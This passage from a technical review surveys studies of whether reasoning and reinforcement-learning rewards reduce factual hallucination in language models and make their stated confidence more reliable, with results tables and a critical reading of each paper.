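Li and Ng add a factuality score to the usual reward of 1 or 0 for the answer. A verifier, Vectara's HHEM, compares each sentence of the trace with Wikipedia passages supplied for the question. A supported sentence scores 1, a contradicted one −1 and an unrelated one 0, and the factuality score is the average over the trace. Their method also reverses the advantage of individual sentences, so that training makes a contradicted sentence less likely even in a successful response, and a supported sentence more likely even in a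 failed one. A correct answer would no longer reinforce a false aside about Arizona that came before it.

They trained three small models on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematics problems.

| Starting model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 35.7% → 75.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.7% → 54.0% | 38.4% → 64.7% | 51.6% → 74.7% |
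| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 26.4% → 41.1% | 36.7% → 67.1% | 33.1% → 68.3% |

These small models improved at mathematics as well as truthfulness, so learning to reason did not make them less truthful. Some of the gain would have come from any RL on the same questions. To isolate the effect of the new reward, Li and Ng also trained Qwen2.5-7B on the same mixture with a reward for the answer alone, and this version did worse on both MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA. That is good evidence for their method, but in HaluEval-QA a model judges between two given answers, so the experiment does not show whether the model would invent fewer facts when it has to recall an answer.

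Ren, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *KnowRL*, did test recall. They worked with two 7-billion-parameter reasoning models, DeepSeek's distilled Qwen and Skywork-OR1, which other developers had trained with RL. After a short round of SFT, their RL stage gave 2 points for a correct answer. An incorrect one received

−1 + min(F/15, 1),

where F is the number of claims in the trace that Wikipedia supports. A further point depended on the format.

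The table compares each original model with a version given only SFT on similar material and a version trained with the full method. The SimpleQA column shows the percentage of attempted answers that were correct, so 100% minus this figure is the error rate when the model answers.

| Model | SimpleQA | Chinese SimpleQA | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 34.3% | 16.7% |
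| with SFT only | 4.1% | 12.7% | 30.3% | 16.7% |
| with KnowRL | 4.6% | 13.9% | 37.4% | 13.3% |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 5.2% | 13.3% | 31.3% | 6.7% |
| with SFT only | 4.9% | 14.9% | 32.3% | 16.7% |
| with KnowRL | 4.6% | 16.2% | 34.3% | 10.0% |

Reasoning ability was largely preserved, with the distilled model's AIME score falling by one problem out of 30, but the factual results were mixed. On SimpleQA, the distilled model's error rate on the questions it answered fell from 98.1% to 95.4%, but SFT alone achieved most of that reduction, and Skywork's error rate rose slightly. Both models improved on the Chinese questions. Ren and colleagues do not report how often the models abstained.

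The reward's design may explain the small gains. It counts supported claims but doesn't penalise false ones, so a model can raise its score by adding well-known facts to a wrong answer. When the final answer is right, the trace doesn't affect the reward, so the reward does nothing to reduce the false claims that Atmakuru and Goyal studied. It also has no separate score for an abstention.

Ren and colleagues also tried leaving out parts of the reward. With the distilled model, after the initial SFT, rewarding format alone gave 3.7% on SimpleQA. Adding the reward for supported facts raised this to 6.2%, the best result in the study. Adding the reward for correct answers as well lowered it to 4.6%. We would expect this drop if rewarding correct answers encourages guessing, but the same change made little difference on Chinese SimpleQA and slightly improved the score on TruthfulQA. Because the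 scores are so low and each version was trained only once, the drop on SimpleQA is only weak evidence that the reward for correct answers did harm.

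## Whether longer reasoning helps or harms a factual answer

Ren and colleagues trained their models to reason more factually. Developers and users of a finished model have a simpler option, because many models have settings that turn reasoning off or control its length. More reasoning may not help with a question such as who wrote a particular novel, which has no steps to work through.

### Facts that a model recalls only after reasoning

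Zorik Gekhman and colleagues at Google Research and two Israeli universities studied such questions in *Thinking to Recall* (March 2026) by running Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used SimpleQA-Verified, a corrected set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and 1,000 questions from EntityQuestions, which follow simple templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?" They collected up to 100 responses per question in each mode.

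Their main measure, pass@k, estimates the chance that at least one of k responses is right. If c of n responses to a question are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For a question with 5 right responses out of 100, pass@1 is 5% and pass@10 is about 42%. The reported score is the average over all questions.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both sets, and the gap often widened with more tries. The score nearly doubled in some cases, such as Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified. Qwen3-32B was the weakest of the three models and had the largest relative gain. The paper suggests that weaker models have more stored facts that they can't produce directly. A low starting score also contributes, because the same gain in points is a larger percentage of it.

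Pass@k does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. If one of a model's 100 responses is right, pass@k is the same whether the other 99 are invented names or "I don't know". A higher pass@100 shows that the model can reach more facts, but it doesn't show that the single response a user normally sees is safer to believe.

The gains do not seem to come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact. The more complex questions did not clearly benefit more, although there were too few for a precise comparison.

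*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that reasoning mainly helps models recall facts they have already stored. The two papers share two authors. The benefit was largest where direct recall was weakest, and frontier models could recall 10% to 20% of facts only by reasoning. They also gave the right answer more consistently when reasoning, so a wider variety of guesses does not explain most of the gain.

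### Filler text and related facts

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether a reasoning trace helps regardless of its content by replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash's traces with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length. The model's accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so switching to reasoning mode alone does not explain the gain. The model performs more computation when the text before its answer is longer, and apparently uses some of it for recall.

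For example, without reasoning the model gave the wrong year for the chemist Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the right year, 2018, after a real reasoning trace that contained no useful facts, and again after filler of the same length.

More filler was not always better. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,000 tokens and declined from about 4,000.

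The facts in a reasoning trace also helped. The researchers extracted them, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and showed the model the rest with reasoning off. It did considerably better with these facts than with a similar amount of filler. With reasoning off, the model named the wrong man as the tenth king of Nepal, but it correctly named Birendra after reading a list of the earlier kings.

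*Thinking to Recall* attributes most of the benefit of reasoning to related facts, but this conclusion concerns pass@k over many tries. On a single try, filler text accounted for most of the benefit. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 27.9% of SimpleQA-Verified questions correctly with its own reasoning traces, less than two points more than with filler on nearly the same questions.

### False facts in the trace

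A model that recalls facts as hints while reasoning can also make them up. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check the facts in each reasoning trace with a search engine. On SimpleQA-Verified, 41.4% of the traces with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On EntityQuestions, the shares were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question. They plotted each question's success rate when the trace contained false facts against its success rate when the trace contained only correct ones. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, and the researchers interpret a slope below 1 as a sign of harm.

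This evidence is weaker than it looks. Some of the success rates may be based on as few as ten traces, and random variation in the rates on the horizontal axis pulls a fitted slope below 1 even if false facts do no harm. The comparison also can't show whether false facts led the model to a wrong answer or the model settled on a wrong answer first and then invented facts to fit it.

Choosing only reasoning traces whose facts were all correct would have raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. However, this method needs a search engine to check the facts, and a system with a search engine could look up the answer instead.

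### Making an existing trace longer

In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) made 14 reasoning models reason for longer. For most commercial models and gpt-oss-20b, they raised the built-in effort setting or token limit. For the distilled DeepSeek models and Qwen3, they added the word "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop reasoning, up to 12 times.

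The models answered 800 questions from SimpleQA, 600 questions of wide public interest from FACTS Parametric, and 824 from FRAMES. Answering a FRAMES question, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died, often requires several facts. Most of the models had instructions to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 received different instructions because they had refused more than 80% of the questions.

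Longer reasoning did not consistently improve accuracy for most models. o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. The share of false answers changed much more, as the following SimpleQA results show.

| Model | Change in overall error rate with longer reasoning |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | +25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | more than +15 points |
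| o3-mini | +12 points |
| GPT-5 | +9 points |
| Grok-3 mini | −4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | more than −12 points |

Zhao and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to how often the models attempt an answer. At high effort, 95.0% of gpt-oss-20b's new false answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had left unanswered at low effort. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a false answer, it abstained in 93.1% of cases and gave the right answer in the rest. The distilled Qwen model abstained in 88.8% of such cases.

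These percentages partly follow from the models' low accuracy. gpt-oss-20b answers so few SimpleQA questions correctly that most of its responses that weren't false had to be abstentions. The nearly level accuracy is stronger evidence, because if a model gets no more answers right, every extra false answer must replace an abstention.

#### How an uncertain guess becomes an answer

One question was when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. The correct year is 1993. At low effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years and abstained. At high effort, it suggested 2005, wrote that it remembered a fellows list and a CV that gave that year, and eventually answered 2005. The high-effort trace kept returning to the same wrong year, much like the repetition that Yao and colleagues found.

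Zhao and colleagues see a pattern of confirmation bias, in which the model builds support for its first guess. They report that the wrong answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the trace at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. But the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so an answer that appeared after the same number of tokens as at low effort would have been less than 6% of the way through. The wrong answers therefore probably appeared after more tokens at high effort, and this result does not show that the model committed to an answer sooner. The Mylopoulos trace is better evidence of confirmation bias, though it is a single example.

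For some questions, a model answers wrongly because its reasoning is too short. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was asked who would have been British prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With its reasoning limited to 256 tokens, it got only as far as the new birth year and wrongly answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have turned ten in 1968 and correctly answered Harold Wilson.

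#### Voting among several answers

The same study also used the extra computation to generate separate responses and take the most common answer. With 15 responses instead of one, the share of false answers fell by about 8 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for the distilled Qwen 14B model. Accuracy barely improved for most models. For Qwen3-8B on SimpleQA, 96.7% of the false answers that voting removed became abstentions. If a model invents a different name each time it answers, "I don't know" can easily be its most common response. Voting therefore favors consistent answers, unlike pass@k, which gives full credit if any one of the k responses is correct, even by luck.

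### A limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues use information theory to explain why accuracy levels off. Suppose a question has m equally likely answers and the model's parameters contain I bits of information about the right one. However long the model reasons without outside help, the chance that it fails to give the right answer is at least

1 − (I + 1)/log₂ m.

A birthday has 365 possible answers, so log₂ m is about 8.5. The formula gives a minimum failure rate of 88% for a model with no information about the birthday, while a blind guess fails 99.7% of the time. With 4 bits of information, the minimum failure rate falls to 41%. The formula counts abstentions as failures, so it does not predict how many false answers a model will give.

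This limit is consistent with the gains in *Thinking to Recall*. Reasoning can help a model retrieve a king's name that it can't produce directly, but only if the model has stored the name.

An experiment with GPT-5 mini also supports this distinction. The model answered questions that require hard-to-find web pages, either with a search tool or with no outside information. With search, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without search, nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

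### References altered to fit a request

Reasoning can also make a model follow its instructions more closely, which is harmful if the model can follow them only by making something up. In *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, Niimi (2026) asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten well-known journal articles on each of 25 computer science topics. Many of the best-known papers on these topics appeared at conferences instead. The models were told to fill in every field and add no explanation, so they could not abstain without breaking the instructions.

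Twenty students looked up the references, and Niimi checked their work. The table gives the share of each model's 250 references in each category, first with little or no reasoning and then with more. The last row is the remainder.

| Reference | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Real paper, but not a journal article | 74.8% → 13.2% | 66.0% → 26.0% |
| Real paper, altered to look like a journal article | 4.8% → 10.8% | 6.8% → 12.8% |
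| No such paper | 8.0% → 10.8% | 6.0% → 12.0% |
| None of these errors | 12.4% → 65.2% | 21.2% → 49.2% |

(For GPT-5.2 without reasoning, one of Niimi's tables gives 8.8% for invented papers, but another gives 20 out of 250, which is 8.0%.)

In one altered reference, a model changed a paper's venue from the NeurIPS conference to an IEEE journal and made up the issue and page numbers. A reader who searched for the title would find a real paper and might not notice the change.

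Niimi presents the results as a trade-off between following instructions and factual accuracy. Reasoning also greatly increased the share of references that met the request (last row), which supports a more favourable view of it. The number of references with accurate details, whether or not they came from journals, rose from 140 to 166 for GPT-5.2 but fell from 158 to 123 for Gemini. The increase in invented papers was statistically significant only for Gemini.

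Neither model is small. A small model would recall fewer suitable articles and might invent more references under the same instructions, but this experiment did not test that.

### Small models with reasoning on and off

A later version of the study by Zhao and colleagues, with experiments up to March 2026, includes two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly, answered wrongly or left unanswered. The last column is 100% minus the other two.

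| Model | Test | Reasoning | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | SimpleQA | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | Off | 4.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | SimpleQA | On | 3.4% | 33.1% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | Off | 8.3% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | FRAMES | On | 17.0% | 37.4% | 45.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | Off | 8.6% | 37.0% | 54.4% |
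| Qwen3-14B | FRAMES | On | 18.3% | 34.1% | 47.6% |

On SimpleQA, reasoning cut Qwen3-8B's false answers by more than half, while accuracy barely changed (it fell by half a point, or about four questions). The model abstained far more often, but when it did answer, its error rate fell only from 95% to 90%. On FRAMES, where working through the steps can help, reasoning doubled the number of correct answers, and the error rate when answering fell from 89% to 69%.

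The SimpleQA result depends heavily on the instructions. With a prompt that did not suggest abstaining, Qwen3-8B gave false answers to more than 90% of the questions even with reasoning on. Perhaps reasoning mainly helped the model follow the instruction to answer only when sure, just as it helped GPT-5.2 follow the instruction to list journal articles. Zhao and colleagues did not test this.

AbstentionBench found that models that had learned to reason by imitation abstained less than their counterparts. That comparison measured the effect of reasoning training, which Qwen3-8B had already had in both modes, so it does not necessarily conflict with these results.

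#### Answers that reasoning corrects or spoils

Easier questions leave more room for recall to improve. In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on TriviaQA with and without reasoning. For each model, they counted the questions it got right only with reasoning and those it got right only without it. The accuracy figures below are calculated from these counts.

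| Parameters | Accuracy, off → on | Right only with reasoning | Right only without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 24.7% → 31.6% | 12.3% | 5.4% |
| 4 billion | 39.8% → 46.1% | 12.2% | 5.8% |
| 8 billion | 52.2% → 56.4% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| 14 billion | 59.1% → 62.8% | 10.5% | 6.8% |
| 32 billion | 61.2% → 65.1% | 10.2% | 6.3% |

Reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled at every model size, and the smallest model gained the most. But it also spoiled a larger share of the small models' correct direct answers, about 22% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for the 32-billion-parameter model. Some of these changes would happen between any two runs of the same model, since its responses vary. The counts also treat abstentions as incorrect, so a spoiled answer may be an abstention rather than a false answer.

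Wang, Zheng and colleagues use RL to reduce these losses. Their method puts responses with and without reasoning in the same GRPO group, and gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. Suppose one of four reasoned responses is right and all four direct ones are right. The right reasoned response would have an advantage of 1.73 in a group of only reasoned responses, but 0.77 in the mixed group. The advantage of each wrong reasoned response would fall from −0.58 to −1.29. Training therefore encourages reasoning less on questions that the model answers well directly. They report better results on six factual tests for the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. However, an abstention gets the same −1 as an error, so training still encourages guessing.

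#### Newer small models

More recent small models do not necessarily abstain when they reason. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives March 2026 scores on AA-Omniscience, which invites abstention, for models with reasoning turned on. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 answered 12.8% of the questions correctly and had a net score of −57, so it must have answered about 70% wrongly. The 9-billion-parameter model had a similar share of wrong answers. The article has no scores for either model with reasoning turned off, so it does not show whether reasoning helped or harmed them.

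Turning thinking mode off may not stop all reasoning, either. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests whether doing so removes visible reasoning before the answer in Qwen3-4B and three larger models. If a model reasons in its visible answer instead of in a separate trace, comparing its performance with thinking mode on and off will understate the effect of reasoning.

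### Which findings apply below 10 billion parameters

The best-supported finding for small models is that reasoning improves recall on ordinary quiz questions, because the TriviaQA comparison includes three models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, all from the Qwen3 family. Zhao and colleagues found that lengthening the reasoning trace had no consistent effect on accuracy or false answers in Qwen3-8B and in distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They lengthened these traces only by adding "Wait", which may work differently from a built-in effort setting. The large drop in false answers on SimpleQA was measured only in Qwen3-8B, with instructions that encouraged it to abstain.

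For models this small, the claim that more reasoning effort leads to more false answers is an extrapolation. The smallest model of known size with a clear increase is gpt-oss-20b. The experiments with filler, related facts and false facts all used Gemini 2.5 Flash. A smaller model might gain more from recalling related facts if it has more stored facts that it can't produce directly. But more of the facts it recalls may also be false, as Atmakuru and Goyal found for the smaller Qwen3 models. Repeating the filler and fact-list experiments across the Qwen3 family, with separate counts of wrong answers and abstentions, would show which effect is larger.

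## Whether reasoning makes stated confidence more reliable

A model that often invents facts would still be useful if its users could tell which answers to doubt. One simple way to find out is to ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage along with each answer. This takes a single response, whereas Yao and colleagues measured calibration by asking every question ten times. It also works with commercial models whose developers keep the internal probabilities private.

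### Scoring a stated confidence

Suppose a model answers n questions. Let q be its stated confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and let a be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. In this notation,

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (q − a)².

For the expected calibration error, testers usually form ten groups by confidence. If group m holds n_m answers, then

ECE = Σ (n_m/n) × |accuracy in group m − average confidence in group m|.

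If a model gives ten answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets four right, all ten answers fall into one group with an accuracy of 0.4 and an average confidence of 0.9, so the ECE is 0.5. Each right answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the Brier sum and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/10 = 0.49.

Neither number directly measures how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The next table gives the scores for the same ten answers with different stated confidences.

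| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 40% for every answer | 0 | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| 95% for right answers, 85% for wrong ones | 0.53 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 90% for right answers, 10% for wrong ones | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1 |

A model that always states 40% is perfectly calibrated on average, but its percentages don't help a user choose which answers to believe. The model that states 95% or 85% has the worst ECE in the table, yet a user who knew to discard every answer below 90% would keep exactly the four right ones.

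### Better confidence at the same size

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts, all with about 32 billion parameters. They used 1,000 questions from each of six sets: TriviaQA, the unambiguous factual questions of NonambigQA, and the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro. The models stated their confidence by choosing one of ten labelled ranges, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90% to 100%).

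The table gives the factual results for four of the six, first for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model.

| Reasoning model | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC | NonambigQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.129 → 0.042 | 0.769 → 0.782 | 0.297 → 0.195 | 0.720 → 0.749 | 51.7% → 49.1% |
| OR1-Preview | 0.129 → 0.052 | 0.769 → 0.795 | 0.297 → 0.219 | 0.720 → 0.759 | 51.7% → 47.0% |
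| GLM-Z1 | 0.084 → 0.029 | 0.675 → 0.777 | 0.246 → 0.209 | 0.643 → 0.721 | 64.0% → 57.0% |
| EXAONE-Deep | 0.130 → 0.104 | 0.749 → 0.763 | 0.302 → 0.288 | 0.721 → 0.743 | 51.1% → 45.2% |

All four reasoning models answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly than their non-reasoning counterparts, but their stated confidence was more accurate. The improvement therefore did not come from recalling more facts. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5 placed more than 80% of its answers in the top two confidence ranges, while the distilled model spread its answers more widely.

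Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 combinations of model and test. Their tables show 32, because the distilled Qwen model had a slightly higher expected calibration error than its counterpart on the mathematical part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 compared with 0.094). Two other reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, have identical results to three decimal places on all six tests. The tables may list one model's results twice, which would make another six combinations doubtful.

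The distilled model's advantage in AUROC also depends on how its tokens are chosen. The main tests always used the most probable next token. With the random sampling recommended for this model, its AUROC fell to 0.767 on TriviaQA and 0.716 on NonambigQA, slightly below its counterpart's scores in the main tests. Its ECE remained clearly better.

### Which parts of the trace matter

To find out what in a reasoning trace improves confidence, Yoon and colleagues edited the distilled Qwen model's traces and had the model answer again from the edited versions. In one version they cut the final passage in which the model assessed its confidence. They used GPT-4.1 to make two others, one without hedges such as "I think" and "maybe", and one with only the steps that supported the final answer, without alternatives or backtracking.

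| Trace | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the assessment of confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges | 0.109 | 0.837 | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives or backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.689 | 0.359 | 0.618 |

When alternatives and backtracking were edited out of a trace, the model was about as overconfident as it was with no trace at all. This makes sense because the editing removed any reasons to doubt the answer. In one unedited trace, the model was asked which reformer set up Athens' council of 500. Its answer was Cleisthenes throughout, but its confidence dipped when it considered Pericles and recovered when it ruled him out.

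Removing the hedges made the model more overconfident but better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TriviaQA, it then gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 95% or 65%, and most of those at 95% were right. This resembles the split between 95% and 85% in the ten-answer example.

Models without reasoning training can get some of the same benefit. Yoon and colleagues put three of the distilled model's traces into the prompts of ordinary chat models as examples. On NonambigQA, the ECE of GLM-4 fell from 0.338 to 0.126, below the 0.209 of its reasoning counterpart, GLM-Z1. The ECE of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE fell by only 0.04 to 0.05. The benefit seems to come largely from weighing alternatives before answering. Extending a trace by adding "Wait" did not reliably help further.

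### High confidence in wrong answers

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reached a less favourable conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They asked o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a reasoning version of Gemini 2.0 Flash to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. The models often stated confidence above 85%, even for wrong answers. Calibration was good on two older multiple-choice tests, where every model scored above 90%, but poor on SimpleQA, where none reached 40%.

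The models' stated confidence was high on both easy and hard tests, so their expected calibration error (ECE) depended mostly on how many answers were right. Across the five tests, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and close to −1 for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. Claude's correlation was weaker, at −0.69, which suggests that its confidence followed the difficulty of the questions somewhat better.

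Mei and colleagues varied the reasoning effort for o3-mini and Claude. On average across the tests, accuracy and calibration both improved with more effort, although they write in their summary that deeper reasoning makes models more overconfident. On GPQA, a set of science questions where working through steps helps, high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and cut the expected calibration error (ECE) by 5.5 points compared with low effort. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose much more.

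They also analyzed just the questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so the ECE equals the average stated confidence. It rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude from low to high effort. This is good evidence that longer reasoning can increase a model's confidence in a wrong answer. It does not establish that stated confidence became less useful overall, because confidence in right answers may have risen just as much.

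Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning trace and answer to a fresh copy of the same model and asked for a new confidence estimate. When they told the copy to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but worsened for Claude. A neutral request that didn't mention flaws slightly increased the average error.

#### Guessing what experts believe

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, tested a different skill, judging how well scientific claims are supported. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) labels many statements in its reports with the experts' confidence, from "low" to "very high". Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and asked models to guess them. They also asked models to classify 1,053 substances and exposures by the strength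 of the evidence that they cause cancer.

Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested with reasoning limits between 0 and 24,576 tokens. On the climate statements, accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a short trace, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum. The model's average guess was 6% too confident without reasoning and 21.3% at 384 tokens. On the cancer classifications, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens.

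The early gain in accuracy amounts to only ten more correct labels out of 300 climate statements and could be chance. The shift towards higher confidence is more convincing because it appeared on both sets. But the model was estimating how confident scientists are in a claim, not its confidence in its own answer, so the result is only indirect evidence about whether a user can trust its percentages.

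Lacombe and colleagues also report that web search raised accuracy to 88.3%, and infer that access to evidence matters more than reasoning. But the IPCC prints each label directly after the statement, so the model may simply have found the missing label.

### Why the studies disagree

| | Yoon and colleagues | Mei and colleagues | Lacombe and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Reasoning models with their counterparts | Four reasoning models, two of them at three levels of effort | One model at different reasoning limits |
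| Accuracy on hard factual questions | 45% to 57% (NonambigQA) | Under 40% (SimpleQA) | 36% to 45% (climate labels) |
| Size | 32 billion parameters | Mostly undisclosed | Undisclosed |
| Confidence format | Ten labelled ranges | A percentage | The experts' own labels |

Part of the conflict is only apparent, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart and still be badly overconfident, as the distilled Qwen model was on NonambigQA.

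Question difficulty probably explains much of the rest. The distilled Qwen model rarely stated confidence below 55%, which did little harm on TriviaQA, where it answered 73% of questions correctly. In tests by Yao and colleagues, the same model answered only 7.4% of SimpleQA questions correctly. If its confidence still averaged 55% there, its ECE would be at least 0.48. Rare facts are therefore a much harder test of stated confidence than quiz questions, especially for a small model.

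The effect of reasoning also depends on the confidence format. Yoon and colleagues repeated their factual tests with bare percentages, the format that Mei and colleagues used. On NonambigQA, reasoning no longer reduced ECE in three of the four pairs, and GLM-Z1's ECE was much higher than GLM-4's (0.306 compared with 0.217). AUROC still improved in all four pairs, by 0.07 to 0.15. With bare percentages on difficult questions, reasoning therefore made confidence better at separating correct answers from incorrect ones, but in most pairs it didn't make the percentages more accurate.

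In a further comparison on NonambigQA, Yoon and colleagues found that the calibration advantage of reasoning models grew with size. Results from 32-billion-parameter models may therefore overstate the calibration gain for an 8-billion-parameter model.

The training route alone does not clearly predict whether reasoning improves calibration. Yoon and colleagues found gains both in a model trained only by imitation and in GLM-Z1, which had SFT and then RL. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) found that calibration worsened after RL alone. Rewarding the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model only for correct answers raised its average ECE from 0.40 to 0.46 on six tests unrelated to the training questions. Its responses on those tests averaged only 142 tokens, which left little room for the alternatives and backtracking that helped the distilled model. The length and style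 of the trace could therefore explain the difference just as well as the training route could.

### A reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues then changed the reward. Their model gives an answer and a confidence q, and receives

R = a − (q − a)²,

where a is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term is the usual reward for being right, and the second subtracts the Brier penalty.

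If an answer has a chance p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)².

The model earns the most on average by stating q = p, because a higher or lower q increases the expected penalty. Its expected reward is then p², which grows with p, so the model should also pick the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with a 20% chance of being right, stating 20% confidence earns 0.04 on average, while stating 90% earns −0.45. Under the ordinary reward, both would earn 0.2 on average.

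The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier penalty, would not work here because it penalizes uncertainty too heavily. The same honest 20% answer would earn about −0.30, so the model could do better by giving an answer certain to be wrong, with a confidence of zero, and earning 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it can never exceed 1.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with each reward on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose answers usually require combining two paragraphs. They supplied eight paragraphs with every question but left out one or both of the necessary ones for two-thirds of the questions, so that the model often had reason to be unsure.

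| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | HotpotQA AUROC | Accuracy on six other tests | ECE on six other tests | AUROC on six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correct answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with the Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. The model trained with the ordinary reward had an ECE of 0.37, an error rate of 37% and an AUROC of 0.50, which are the scores it would get by stating 100% confidence in every answer. Its training had not rewarded accurate confidence, since it had to state a confidence only in the final test.

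The gain only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions. The average ECE was still large, at 0.21, on the other six tests, which include SimpleQA and TriviaQA as well as mathematics, science and common-sense questions. When the model gave several different answers to the same question on these tests, its confidences in them often added up to more than 100%, although at most one answer could be right.

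Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from extra reasoning. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was told to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE on the six tests fell only from 0.46 to 0.39. The model trained with the Brier term reached 0.26 even when it skipped that analysis.

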